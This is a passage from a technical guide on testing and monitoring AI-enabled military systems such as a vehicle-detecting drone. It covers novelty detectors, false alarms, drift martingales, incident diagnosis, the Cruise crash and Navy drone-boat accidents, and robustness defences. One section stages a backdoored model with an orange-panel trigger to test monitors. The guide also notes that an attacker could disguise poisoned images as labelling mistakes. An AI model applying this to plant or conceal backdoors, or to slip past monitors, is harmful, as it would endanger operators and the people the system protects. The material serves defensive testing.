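Feature-based detectors use the list of numbers, called features, that the network calculates just before it chooses a class. Engineers work out the average features μ(c) of each class in the training data and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those averages. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

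score(x) = smallest value over c of (φ(x) − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ(c))

Here φ(x) is the feature list of image x. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales differences relative to ordinary variation. A difference of 4 counts as 2 for a feature that typically varies by 2, but as 8 for one that typically varies by 0.5. If these are the only two features and they vary independently, the score is 2² + 8² = 68.

### Benchmarks and recent results

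Researchers usually test detectors on a mix of familiar images and images from another dataset. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes one such test, the OpenOOD benchmark. Its familiar images come from ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its novel images come from "near" datasets, which resemble ImageNet-1k, and "far" datasets, such as one of textures.

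One common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random novel image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Another is the share of novel images that a detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. Researchers call this the false positive rate at 95 per cent true positive rate because they count familiar images as the positives.

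*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a detector's miss rate depends on the novel images used to test it. With one strong classifier and the best of 21 detectors chosen for each dataset, the miss rate ranged from 1.2 to 48.2 per cent on 11 older datasets. On the paper's own set of 655 images, it was 65 per cent. The lowest miss rate on that set for any model tested was 51 per cent. The images come from ImageNet, where people had put them in the wrong class. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray.

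That result came from a model trained on both images and text, which compared each picture with the names of familiar classes and thousands of possible unfamiliar ones. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the novel objects, it missed only 6 per cent. In an operational test, however, the names supplied to the model would not include a threat that nobody had anticipated.

A system for one narrow task may be harder to protect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports on models trained on a single domain. One detector, which used features from a general-purpose model, missed about 1 per cent of images from outside the domain but 81 per cent of new classes within it. The paper calls detecting new classes within the domain "largely unsolved". If the drone's detector behaves similarly, it would flag a photograph of a kitchen but probably miss a new kind of armoured vehicle.

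### The criticism by Li and colleagues

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scoring rules cannot solve the problem. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its known classes. Feature-based detectors then check whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence-based detectors check whether the classifier's choice among known classes is uncertain. Neither checks whether the input came from a different source.

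The researchers trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. A Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, little better than guessing. Even when the features contain the right information, a detector may use the wrong ones. Choosing the most useful features for a particular kind of novelty raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind made detection worse for others.

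A classifier's confidence is an unreliable way to detect novel objects. It can be low for a familiar photograph that contains objects from several classes, and high for a novel object. Across 14 image classifiers, confidence-based detectors missed on average more than 60 per cent of novel images at the usual threshold.

Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

- Larger models and more training data helped, but even the largest model tested left more than 5 per cent error on a difficult dataset that no detector using its features could remove.
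- Training a model to be unsure about sample outliers improved detection on most benchmarks. It also cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered conditions, such as noisy images.
- An extra "other" class worked only for novelty like the examples. A model that learned "other" from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles as novel but not hamsters, which were closer to one of its known classes, porcupines.

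A detector needs to compare how probable an input is under the familiar data with how probable it is under the novel data, which requires some idea of what the novel data look like. A generative model estimates only the first probability, using the training data. The researchers illustrate the problem with a simple case in which familiar values cluster around 0 and novel ones around 2, with the same spread of 1. The model would flag a value of −3 before a value of 1.5, because −3 is much less probable for familiar data. Yet −3 is about 3,000 times as probable under the familiar source as under the novel one, while 1.5 is 2.7 times as probable under the novel source as under the familiar one.

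*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to this criticism and largely supports it. In 19 test settings, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the novelty could usually identify it, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, but detectors without those examples could not match the classifier. Detectors are still useful because they often catch inputs that differ greatly from the training data, but testers should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that an input was familiar.

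Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should catch wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs, since a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong predictions are different abilities. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 models and found that some detectors that use internal features were close to chance at separating a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. An operational tester has reason to want both kinds of alarm, because an unfamiliar condition that the system handled may still be one that the test design left out.

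### Why most alarms are false

Novel events are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 video frames show something new, and a detector catches 95 per cent of novel frames and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. It raises 9 or 10 true alarms (0.95 × 10) and about 500 false ones (0.05 × 9,990), so about 2 per cent of its alarms are real. At 30 frames a second, the 500 false alarms arrive in under six minutes.

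| Familiar frames flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9 or 10 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 or 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 49% |

The estimates in the lower rows are optimistic because a stricter threshold would also miss more novel frames. The estimate in the first row is also optimistic if the novelty is subtle. At the best miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the detector would find about five of the ten novel frames and still raise 500 false alarms, so only 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

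### Setting thresholds and combining signals

Testers rarely have examples of the novelty they hope to find, so they can set the detector's threshold from familiar data and the time available for review. If reviewers can examine 60 frames after a day that produces 600,000, the detector should flag about one familiar frame in 10,000. Testers set the threshold by running the detector on ordinary flights and finding the score that only one frame in 10,000 exceeds. They need far more than 10,000 familiar frames, since a sample of that size would contain only about one frame above the threshold. They can also set a second, lower threshold that marks frames in the log without alerting anyone.

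Combining frames can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the novel object stays in view for ten frames, and the monitor sounds an alarm only if it flags at least five frames in a block of ten. If false flags were independent, about one in 16,000 blocks of familiar frames would set off an alarm. The 10,000 frames contain only 1,000 blocks, so they would probably produce no false alarms. In practice, false flags may not be independent, because an odd-looking rock may trigger one in every frame until the drone has passed it. Testers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on whole blocks of real video instead of calculating it from single frames.

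Testers can combine different monitors in two ways. An alarm that sounds when any monitor flags a problem catches more threats but also sounds for every monitor's false alarms, as in the runway experiment. An alarm that sounds only when two monitors flag a problem raises fewer false alarms but misses any threat that only one can detect.

### Detecting gradual change with a running bet

Some changes are too slow to make any single frame look strange. The National Academies mention dirt building up on a sensor and gradual changes in the landscape. A conformal test martingale detects such changes by betting repeatedly against the claim that the data have not changed. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, explain the method, which in simplified form works like this:

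1. The tester starts with a stake of 1.
2. The monitor scores each new observation for familiarity and calculates p, the share of all observations so far that look less familiar. It counts a random fraction of any ties, including the observation itself.
3. It multiplies the stake by 1 − (p − 0.5). An unusually strange observation, with p = 0.1, multiplies the stake by 1.4, while a very ordinary one, with p = 0.9, multiplies it by 0.6.
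4. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 100.

If nothing has changed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The multiplier then averages 1, so the bet is fair. Let q be the probability that the stake ever reaches 100. A tester who stopped betting at that point would have at least 100q on average, but a fair bet cannot raise the average above the starting stake of 1. So q is at most 1/100. This limit, a case of Ville's inequality, holds however long the run lasts. By contrast, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per frame produces more false alarms with every hour of flying.

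Small changes can produce a large stake over many observations. If dust on the lens made every p equal to 0.4, no single observation would stand out, but the stake would grow by 10 per cent each time and pass 100 after 49 observations. Since testers do not know whether a change will push p up or down, Vovk and colleagues divide the stake between bets in both directions and a reserve, and keep moving small amounts of it among them.

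The guarantee holds only if the observations are equally likely to occur in any order while nothing has changed. Neighbouring video frames break this condition because they resemble one another. Testers could use one observation per flight if they fly the planned runs in random order.

Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the data to red wines. With an alarm threshold of 100 and a neural network's prediction errors as the score, the median delay before an alarm was 55 red wines. With another model's absolute errors as the score, the median delay was 720, and there was no alarm in at least a quarter of the simulations. With distance to the nearest training example as the score, the median delay was only 29. This last score is convenient for a field test because it can be computed without the correct answers, but it can also react to changes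 that do not affect accuracy.

The method has two weaknesses over time. First, the stake tends to shrink while nothing is happening, so after a late change it must recover that loss before it can signal the change. Vovk and colleagues address this with procedures that compare the current stake with its earlier values. These procedures no longer limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent, but they guarantee a minimum average time before one occurs. Second, observations made after a change join the comparison pool, so later ones like them begin to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes newer methods that compare every observation with a fixed reference set instead. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) shows that this can be done while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

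An alarm from one of these methods is good evidence that something has changed, but not that the change is harmful. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports experiments in which only a small fraction of martingales detected a change that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 per cent, even when the change followed a period of normal data. Testers therefore still need to check a sample of the system's answers against the correct ones.

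### Testing a monitor on novelty withheld from its designers

A monitor can pass a test because its designers tuned it to the kind of novelty in that test. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect by tuning detectors on some images from a novel dataset and testing them on others from the same dataset. They then repeated the test without tuning on any images from that dataset. The table shows the AUROC of their most flexible linear detector, which uses the classifier's features, alongside a score with no tuning on novel data.

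| Familiar data | Tuned, same novel dataset | Tuned, novel dataset withheld | No tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, tuning made the detector worse at finding new kinds of novelty, although the usual test showed a large improvement. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the test results in this way. For the drone, testers should therefore withhold whole categories, such as every image of a boat or a tractor, rather than a random tenth of the images.

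They also need to confirm that the training data doesn't contain the withheld category. Balachandran's detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, at identifying office memos as novel documents. The model had been trained on memos, so the detector correctly classified them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911.

### Staging a backdoor

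Since testers cannot try every backdoor trigger, they can stage the simulated attack that the National Academies recommend. For the drone, a team separate from the monitor's designers could do this in four steps:

1. Prepare a copy of the model that reports no vehicle whenever an orange panel is in view.
2. Confirm that the copy performs normally without the panel.
3. Fly the copy in a closed test area, with the panel present in some runs and absent in others, without telling the people watching the monitor which is which.
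4. Record every alarm and how long it took, then restore the original model and verify its version.

An easier variant leaves the model unchanged and uses separate software to delete its detections when the panel appears. This can test a monitor that checks the model's outputs, but not one that checks its internal activity, because that activity remains normal.

Testers need the runs without the panel to measure false alarms, because a monitor that always sounds would catch every staged attack. They also need enough runs to estimate the detection rate well. If a monitor detects 18 of 20 staged failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate is roughly 68 to 99 per cent, and that rate applies only to the kind of failure staged. A backdoor that hides one truck on one day may barely change the averages that a performance monitor tracks. Testers should also stage some failures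 that small, and compare the drone's reports with an independent source such as a thermal camera.

### What operators notice

An operator can sometimes catch a failure that no automatic monitor covers, but there is little evidence on how often. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) followed untrained people using a system under three types of simulated attack. Some participants recognised attacks from odd entries on a notifications page or strange movements of a gauge, but several missed one type entirely because they were checking the wrong screens. One noticed an unexpected rise in temperature but dismissed it because nothing else looked wrong. The study was small and its results may not apply to a trained crew, but it suggests that test crews should report anything odd without first deciding whether it is an attack.

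*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that designers should test human oversight as a security control rather than assume it works. The strength of oversight depends on, among other things, workload, time pressure, the interface and whether the operator has evidence that does not come from the AI. An operator who sees only the drone's labels cannot find a truck that the drone failed to label, but might find it if a second screen showed the raw video.

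Testers can measure how well crews notice wrong labels by replaying recorded flights with a few labels altered, after telling crews that some sessions will contain errors but not which ones. They should count the errors crews report, how long crews take to report them, and how many correct labels crews wrongly question. They can repeat the sessions at the end of a shift to see whether fatigue matters, and with the automatic monitor on to see whether it helps. A monitor that raises 500 false alarms in six minutes could easily make crews worse at noticing a real error.

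## Diagnosing an unexpected failure

An alarm or an operator's report shows only that something odd has happened. Engineers need to know what conditions cause the failure, which part of the system goes wrong, how often it happens and how it affects the mission. Suppose the drone that detects vehicles on the ground flies over a parked truck at dusk, and the operator reports an empty road.

### Preserving the evidence

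Testers should first stop the system from changing. They should suspend updates and retraining, and copy the logs before anyone restarts the equipment, because a restart can erase anything held only in working memory. For a software agent, that may include the text it was reading when it failed. Testers should also record a hash of the model file (a short fingerprint calculated from its contents) so they can show later that they studied the version that failed.

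Someone should also photograph the truck and its surroundings before the driver moves it. The crew should write down what they saw before they watch the video together, because they may otherwise remember the video instead of the flight.

### Repeating the event

Testers can replay the recorded sensor data through the same software or fly the mission again. Replay is cheaper and narrows down the cause. If the software misses the truck in every replay, the recorded images are enough to produce the failure. If it misses the truck only sometimes, something inside the system varies, such as a random choice or the timing of frames. If it never misses the truck, the flight probably included something the replay lacks, such as an overheated processor or a slow video link.

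Testers can rearrange the rare-fault formula to find how many repeats they need. If the failure occurs in a share r of independent repeats, they need at least log(0.05) / log(1 − r) repeats for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. With r = 0.1 that is 28.4, so they need 29.

| Share of repeats in which the failure occurs | Repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it again |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
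| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A single repeat in which the drone finds the truck therefore does not rule out a fault in the system. A failure that occurs in 10 per cent of runs would be missed by a single repeat nine times out of ten. Even 29 successful repeats only suggest that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent under those conditions, so testers should record the event as unreproduced and keep it open.

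A low failure rate also slows the search for a cause, because testers would need about 29 good runs after each change to conclude that it had helped. Making the failure more common first is often quicker. If flying a little later in the evening raises the rate to 80 per cent, a change that had no effect would be followed by two good runs only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

### Locating the cause

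Changing one factor at a time works well for diagnosing a failure because testers start from a combination that they know fails, though it is a poor way to explore an operating envelope. Suppose that the truck was far away, the light was poor and the video link was delayed. Testers return one of these factors to normal, repeat the event, then change it back and try the next. If the failure disappears only when they improve the light, the distance and the link probably did not matter. The method can mislead when either of two factors would cause the failure alone. Correcting one then changes nothing, and a tester might wrongly rule out both, so it is worth correcting factors in pairs as well.

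Controlled reruns can show that a plausible explanation is wrong. Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' break-ins after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence.

Testers can also follow the information through the system and find the first point at which it is wrong:

| Suspected source | Check | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Look at the raw images | The truck is already blurred or missing |
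| Training data | Find similar images and check their labels | There are hardly any, or the labels are wrong |
| Model | Run the model alone on the raw images | The truck is clear, but the model misses it |
| Integration | Compare the model's output with the screen recording | The model found the truck, but the label arrived late or not at all |
| Operator | Compare the screen recording with the crew's report | The label was on the screen, but nobody acted on it |
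| Attacker | Compare files and commands with the authorised ones | A file or command has no authorised source |

If testers trace the failure to the model, they still need to find out whether the training data lacked the case or taught the model a false cue. For example, if the model misses trucks at dusk, the training data may have included too few of them. Or the model may have learned to look for the hard shadow beneath a truck, which disappears in weak light. Testers can check the second explanation by editing the shadow out of midday images in which the model found the truck, and by adding a shadow to images of an empty road. If the model then misses the real trucks and reports trucks on the empty road, it is relying on the shadow. The two explanations may both be true, because a model trained almost entirely on sunlit images can do well in training by relying on shadows.

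### Telling an attack from an accident

During a test, the director can compare the time of the failure with the red team's log. The log can explain the failure only if the red team caused it, and a real intruder could also be present. Signs of an attack include a model file whose hash has changed without authorisation, a command from an unknown sender, and an object in the scene with no ordinary purpose. If the failure recurs wherever such an object is moved and stops when testers cover it, that is stronger evidence of an attack than a single failure near the object.

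Some attacks leave the same traces as accidents. If a model ignores vehicles near orange panels, an attacker may have planted a backdoor, or the developer may have happened to collect many pictures of orange panels on empty roads. The model's outputs could be identical in both cases. Testers might be able to tell them apart only from the history of the training data, and a careful attacker would make the poisoned images look like labelling mistakes. Likewise, a log can show that a valid command came from an operator's account without showing whether the operator sent it by mistake or on purpose, or someone else sent it using the operator's password.

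If the evidence doesn't show whether a failure was accidental or deliberate, testers should record the cause as "undetermined" and say what further records would settle the question. They can usually continue the technical diagnosis anyway, because an opponent who learns of an accidental weakness may be able to trigger it deliberately.

### Mapping the extent of the failure

Once testers can reproduce a failure, they vary the conditions around it to find where it stops. If the drone misses the truck with the sun 5 degrees above the horizon and finds it at 45, they try 25 and keep halving the gap, which narrows from 40 degrees to 5 in three steps. If the system's behavior varies between runs, they need to repeat each step, and they will probably find that the failure rate rises gradually instead of jumping at one angle.

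Testers can also use a suspected cause to predict failures in conditions very different from the original event. If the model depends on hard shadows, it should also miss trucks at noon under thick cloud. Flying on a cloudy day tests both the explanation and how widely the failure occurs. Testers should then search old logs for similar cases, group them automatically if there are many, and check whether the cases in each group share a cause or only look alike.

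### Rating severity and exposure

The Department of Defense requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors and vulnerabilities. It also calls for mission-based risk assessments that quantify the risks to users and operations where possible. To rate the risk from a failure, testers need to know both its severity, meaning the harm it does when it occurs, and the mission's exposure to it, meaning how often the conditions for the failure arise during the mission.

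For an environmental threat, the expected number of failures is:

missions × share of missions with the conditions × failure rate under those conditions

If a unit flies 1,000 missions a year, 5 per cent of them pass parked trucks in weak light, and the drone misses the truck in 40 per cent of those, the failure will affect about 20 missions a year. Whether this is tolerable depends on the mission. Missing a truck on a mapping flight may mean repeating the flight, but people could die if the truck is beside a road that a convoy is about to use.

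Multiplying severity by likelihood does not work for an attack, because an opponent can create the conditions that cause the failure. Testers should instead rate severity together with the access, money and time that the attack requires. While the facts are uncertain, it is safer to rate the event by its worst credible consequence and lower the rating later.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) later filed two investigations with the California Public Utilities Commission: one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent's timeline, measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her, runs as follows:

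| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation triggers another stop |
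| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software had a separate routine for choosing the car's response to a collision. It located the impact from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar (laser range-finding) sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one.

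The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not register that the car had arrived. Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor. On this account, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

Exponent also ruled out some plausible explanations. A technician had recalibrated one of the car's cameras that morning, but the maintenance records showed no fault that contributed to the crash. The software had repeatedly lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect the decision to pull over, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. Exponent found no hardware failure or conventional software fault. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) classes the event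 as a functional insufficiency, the kind of problem that ISO 21448 covers.

The recorded data support these findings well, but whether the car could have avoided hitting her depends more on inference. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened about two seconds before that point. Koopman argues that the car could have stopped in time if it had responded immediately to her entering its lane. He also advises readers to assume that both investigations show Cruise in the most favourable light. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and acknowledged that it lacked time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

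Cruise was slow to understand the crash because of how it handled the evidence. Within minutes, the car had sent a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. While this was still the longest video available, staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely after the impact. A contractor had already photographed marks on the road that showed otherwise. An engineer worked out what had happened at 3:45 a.m. from data at the remote-assistance centre. The full video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but the company's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed the rest of the car's data. Cruise also rated the crash as minor at first and took about two hours to raise the rating to the highest level. Automatic recording should therefore continue until the vehicle comes to its final stop, and investigators should ask at once who else holds evidence.

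To map the extent of the failure, Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the hazard as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise estimated that such a collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven roughly five million miles by then, and even at the higher rate, that distance would have had only about a 39 per cent chance of including one. But if the 950 affected systems each drove 40,000 miles a year, such a collision would happen across the fleet roughly between four times a year and once every two or three years.

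Cruise grouped incidents that shared a mechanism, while the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, grouped incidents that involved pedestrians. NHTSA considered two reported crashes together with two public reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise's narrower group helps an engineer correct the collision routine, but someone who looked only at that group could miss a wider problem with how the cars behave around pedestrians.

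### The Navy drone boats

Much less is public about a collision between two uncrewed boats during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. One boat was from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies. Reuters obtained videos and reported that one boat stalled and, while officials tried to fix a software problem, the other hit its side and vaulted over the deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed.

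The footage shows the order of events but not the cause. The moving boat's sensors may have missed the stationary boat, or the moving boat's software may have received an out-of-date position. Investigators would need the sensor data and the messages between the boats to distinguish between these and other possibilities. The public explanation comes from one anonymous person, who told Reuters that the cause was a combination of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

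That person gave the same explanation for an earlier accident, about which more is known. On 23 June, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said a preliminary investigation had found that an "inadvertent command" started the engine. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command.

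Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Manson writes that investigators found an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock, and the boat then entered autonomous mode. In that mode, it had to stay 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while it was tied to the boat towing it. If this is right, the software was following a sensible rule in a situation the rule didn't fit, and testing the software alone might have found nothing wrong. But the account does not explain why the boat later turned back towards the captain, and it is not evidence about the cause of the July collision.

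Summaries can make such explanations sound more certain than they are. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, states as fact that software glitches caused both accidents, and its summary does not mention human error. *Incident 1561*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the June accident, says only that people "reportedly" attributed it to software failures and human error.

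### Recording and sharing a new threat

A useful record lets another team look for the same threat in its own system. It should give the affected versions, the conditions or access required, the effect, the number of failures and repeats, and the suspected cause, with evidence for each claim. It should also list the explanations that testers ruled out, so that nobody investigates them again. Official recall forms can omit some of this information. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) marks the cause as "not reported", although its description of the defect mentions the false side impact.

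MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public knowledge base of threats to AI-enabled systems, where it publishes case studies. It also supports protected or anonymous reporting. MITRE said at the launch of its incident-sharing scheme that anyone can submit an incident and that a group of trusted contributors receives anonymised data. MITRE (2024) designed the incident records to cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The records build on STIX 2.1, a format for exchanging cybersecurity information, so security teams can read them with tools they already have. MITRE (2025) planned to speed up sharing and to produce vulnerability reports that others could verify and reproduce.

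To reproduce a failure, another team may need the sensor model, the software version and the exact conditions, but an opponent could use the same details to cause it. Companies also protect their designs, as the redactions in Exponent's analysis show. Military findings can take a long time to become public. GAO released a public version of a classified 2025 report on the Navy's autonomous systems only in June 2026, according to *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026).

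Testers can sometimes share the mechanism behind a failure and withhold the details. If they reported that "the detector relies on hard shadows and misses trucks in weak light," another team could check its own detector without knowing the drone's name or the light level at which it fails. But publishing even the mechanism can be dangerous, because an opponent who read that sentence would know to move trucks at dusk.

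## Choosing a mitigation

Once testers know what triggers a failure and how far it extends, the programme has to decide what to change. Changing the equipment around the model, or how crews use the system, often reduces the risk sooner than retraining the model, which is slow and can cause regressions.

### Comparing the options

A mitigation is any change that makes a threat less likely to succeed or less harmful. The times below are rough and vary a good deal between programmes.

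| Mitigation | What it changes | Time to apply | Main cost | Unforeseen variants it may cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access | Who can reach the data and the model | Hours to weeks | Slower work for authorised users | New attacks that need the same access |
| Filtering inputs | Data on its way to the model | Days to weeks | Delay and some lost detail | Close relatives of what the filter removes |
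| Retraining with new examples | The model | Weeks to months | New data, retesting, possible regressions | Conditions similar to the examples |
| Adversarial training | The model | Weeks to months | Ordinary accuracy and computing time | Other small changes within the same limit |
| Certified defence | The model and how it runs | Months | Ordinary accuracy and computing time | Every change within a stated size |
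| Simpler backup controller | The system around the model | Months or years | Interrupted missions, more testing | Any cause that leads to a monitored limit |
| Operating limit | When and where crews use the system | Hours | Lost missions | Any failure in the excluded conditions |
| Operators' procedures | What people do | Days | Workload and training | Failures that a person can see |

The National Academies call restricted access the first line of defence, and the measures they list are mostly ordinary computer security, such as authentication and limits on request rates. Testers can use the red team's record of the access each attack needed to judge whether restricting access will be enough. For a software agent, restricting access also means removing permissions it doesn't need. For example, an agent that cannot send email cannot email a password to a stranger, however the request is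 worded.

Filters clean or reject inputs before they reach the model. The drone's vehicle-detection software could smooth each video frame to remove fine printed patterns, but this would also blur distant trucks.

Retraining with new examples suits failures that occur in conditions missing from the training data. The National Academies warn that data from operations may include scenes that an opponent has staged, so that retraining gradually shifts the model in the opponent's favour. Images that testers record on their own range are safer. Testers also need to measure how long retraining takes. The Department of Defense's guidebook notes that, before the US military fields an autonomous weapon, a review must confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later.

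### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs by attacking it throughout its training. Engineers first set a limit, ε, on how much an attacker may change an image. Then they repeat this loop:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, search for the change within the limit that most increases the model's error. The usual search takes several small steps, each in the direction that raises the error fastest, and trims any change that exceeds the limit.
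3. Adjust the model's parameters so that it does better on the altered images.
4. Take another batch and search again, because the worst changes for the old parameters may not be the worst for the new ones.

In symbols, the engineers look for the parameters that minimise

average over the training images of [ maximum of L(x + δ, y) over every change δ no larger than ε ]

where x is an image, y its correct label and L the model's error. The inner search makes training expensive. If it takes ten steps, each batch needs roughly 11 times the usual computation.

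The larger drawback is usually a loss of ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. Papers on adversarial training rarely report how well the same network would have done without it, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives averages, and its last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design.

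| Images | Largest change allowed | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 levels per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 levels per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

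About half of the comparisons rely on a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Among exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The ImageNet loss may be an underestimate, since Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracy from an older training recipe although a better one exists. The newest adversarially trained models in the comparison date from 2024. The most resistant CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered images and 75.3 per cent of attacked ones, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5 per cent on unaltered images.

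A team can estimate whether this trade-off is worthwhile. On the first row's averages, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 7.6 percentage points, and the trained model gets 53.4 per cent of attacked images right. Even if an ordinary model got every attacked image wrong, adversarial training would improve overall accuracy only if attackers altered more than about 12 per cent of all images, since 7.6 / (7.6 + 53.4) = 0.12. However, average accuracy may be the wrong measure if attackers alter only the few images that decide the mission.

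Training against a stronger attacker does not necessarily add much protection. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising the attacker's limit to 10 levels for the later part of training lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent but increased accuracy under the toughest attack only from 50.7 to 50.9 per cent.

Adversarial training also covers only the kinds of change used in training. A model that has learned to resist faint changes to individual pixels will not necessarily recognise a Marine under a cardboard box. The National Academies committee suggests adding the red team's successful attacks to the training data, but also cautions that someone who queries a heavily trained model may be able to work out which attacks it was trained on.

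### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

A certified defence, unlike adversarial training, comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing. The system adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

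R = (s/2) × (PhiInv(pA) − PhiInv(pB))

Here s is the noise level, pA is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is an upper bound on the probability that it gets the second most common one. PhiInv is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A standard normal variable falls below 2.326 in 99 per cent of cases, so PhiInv(0.99) = 2.326. If s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

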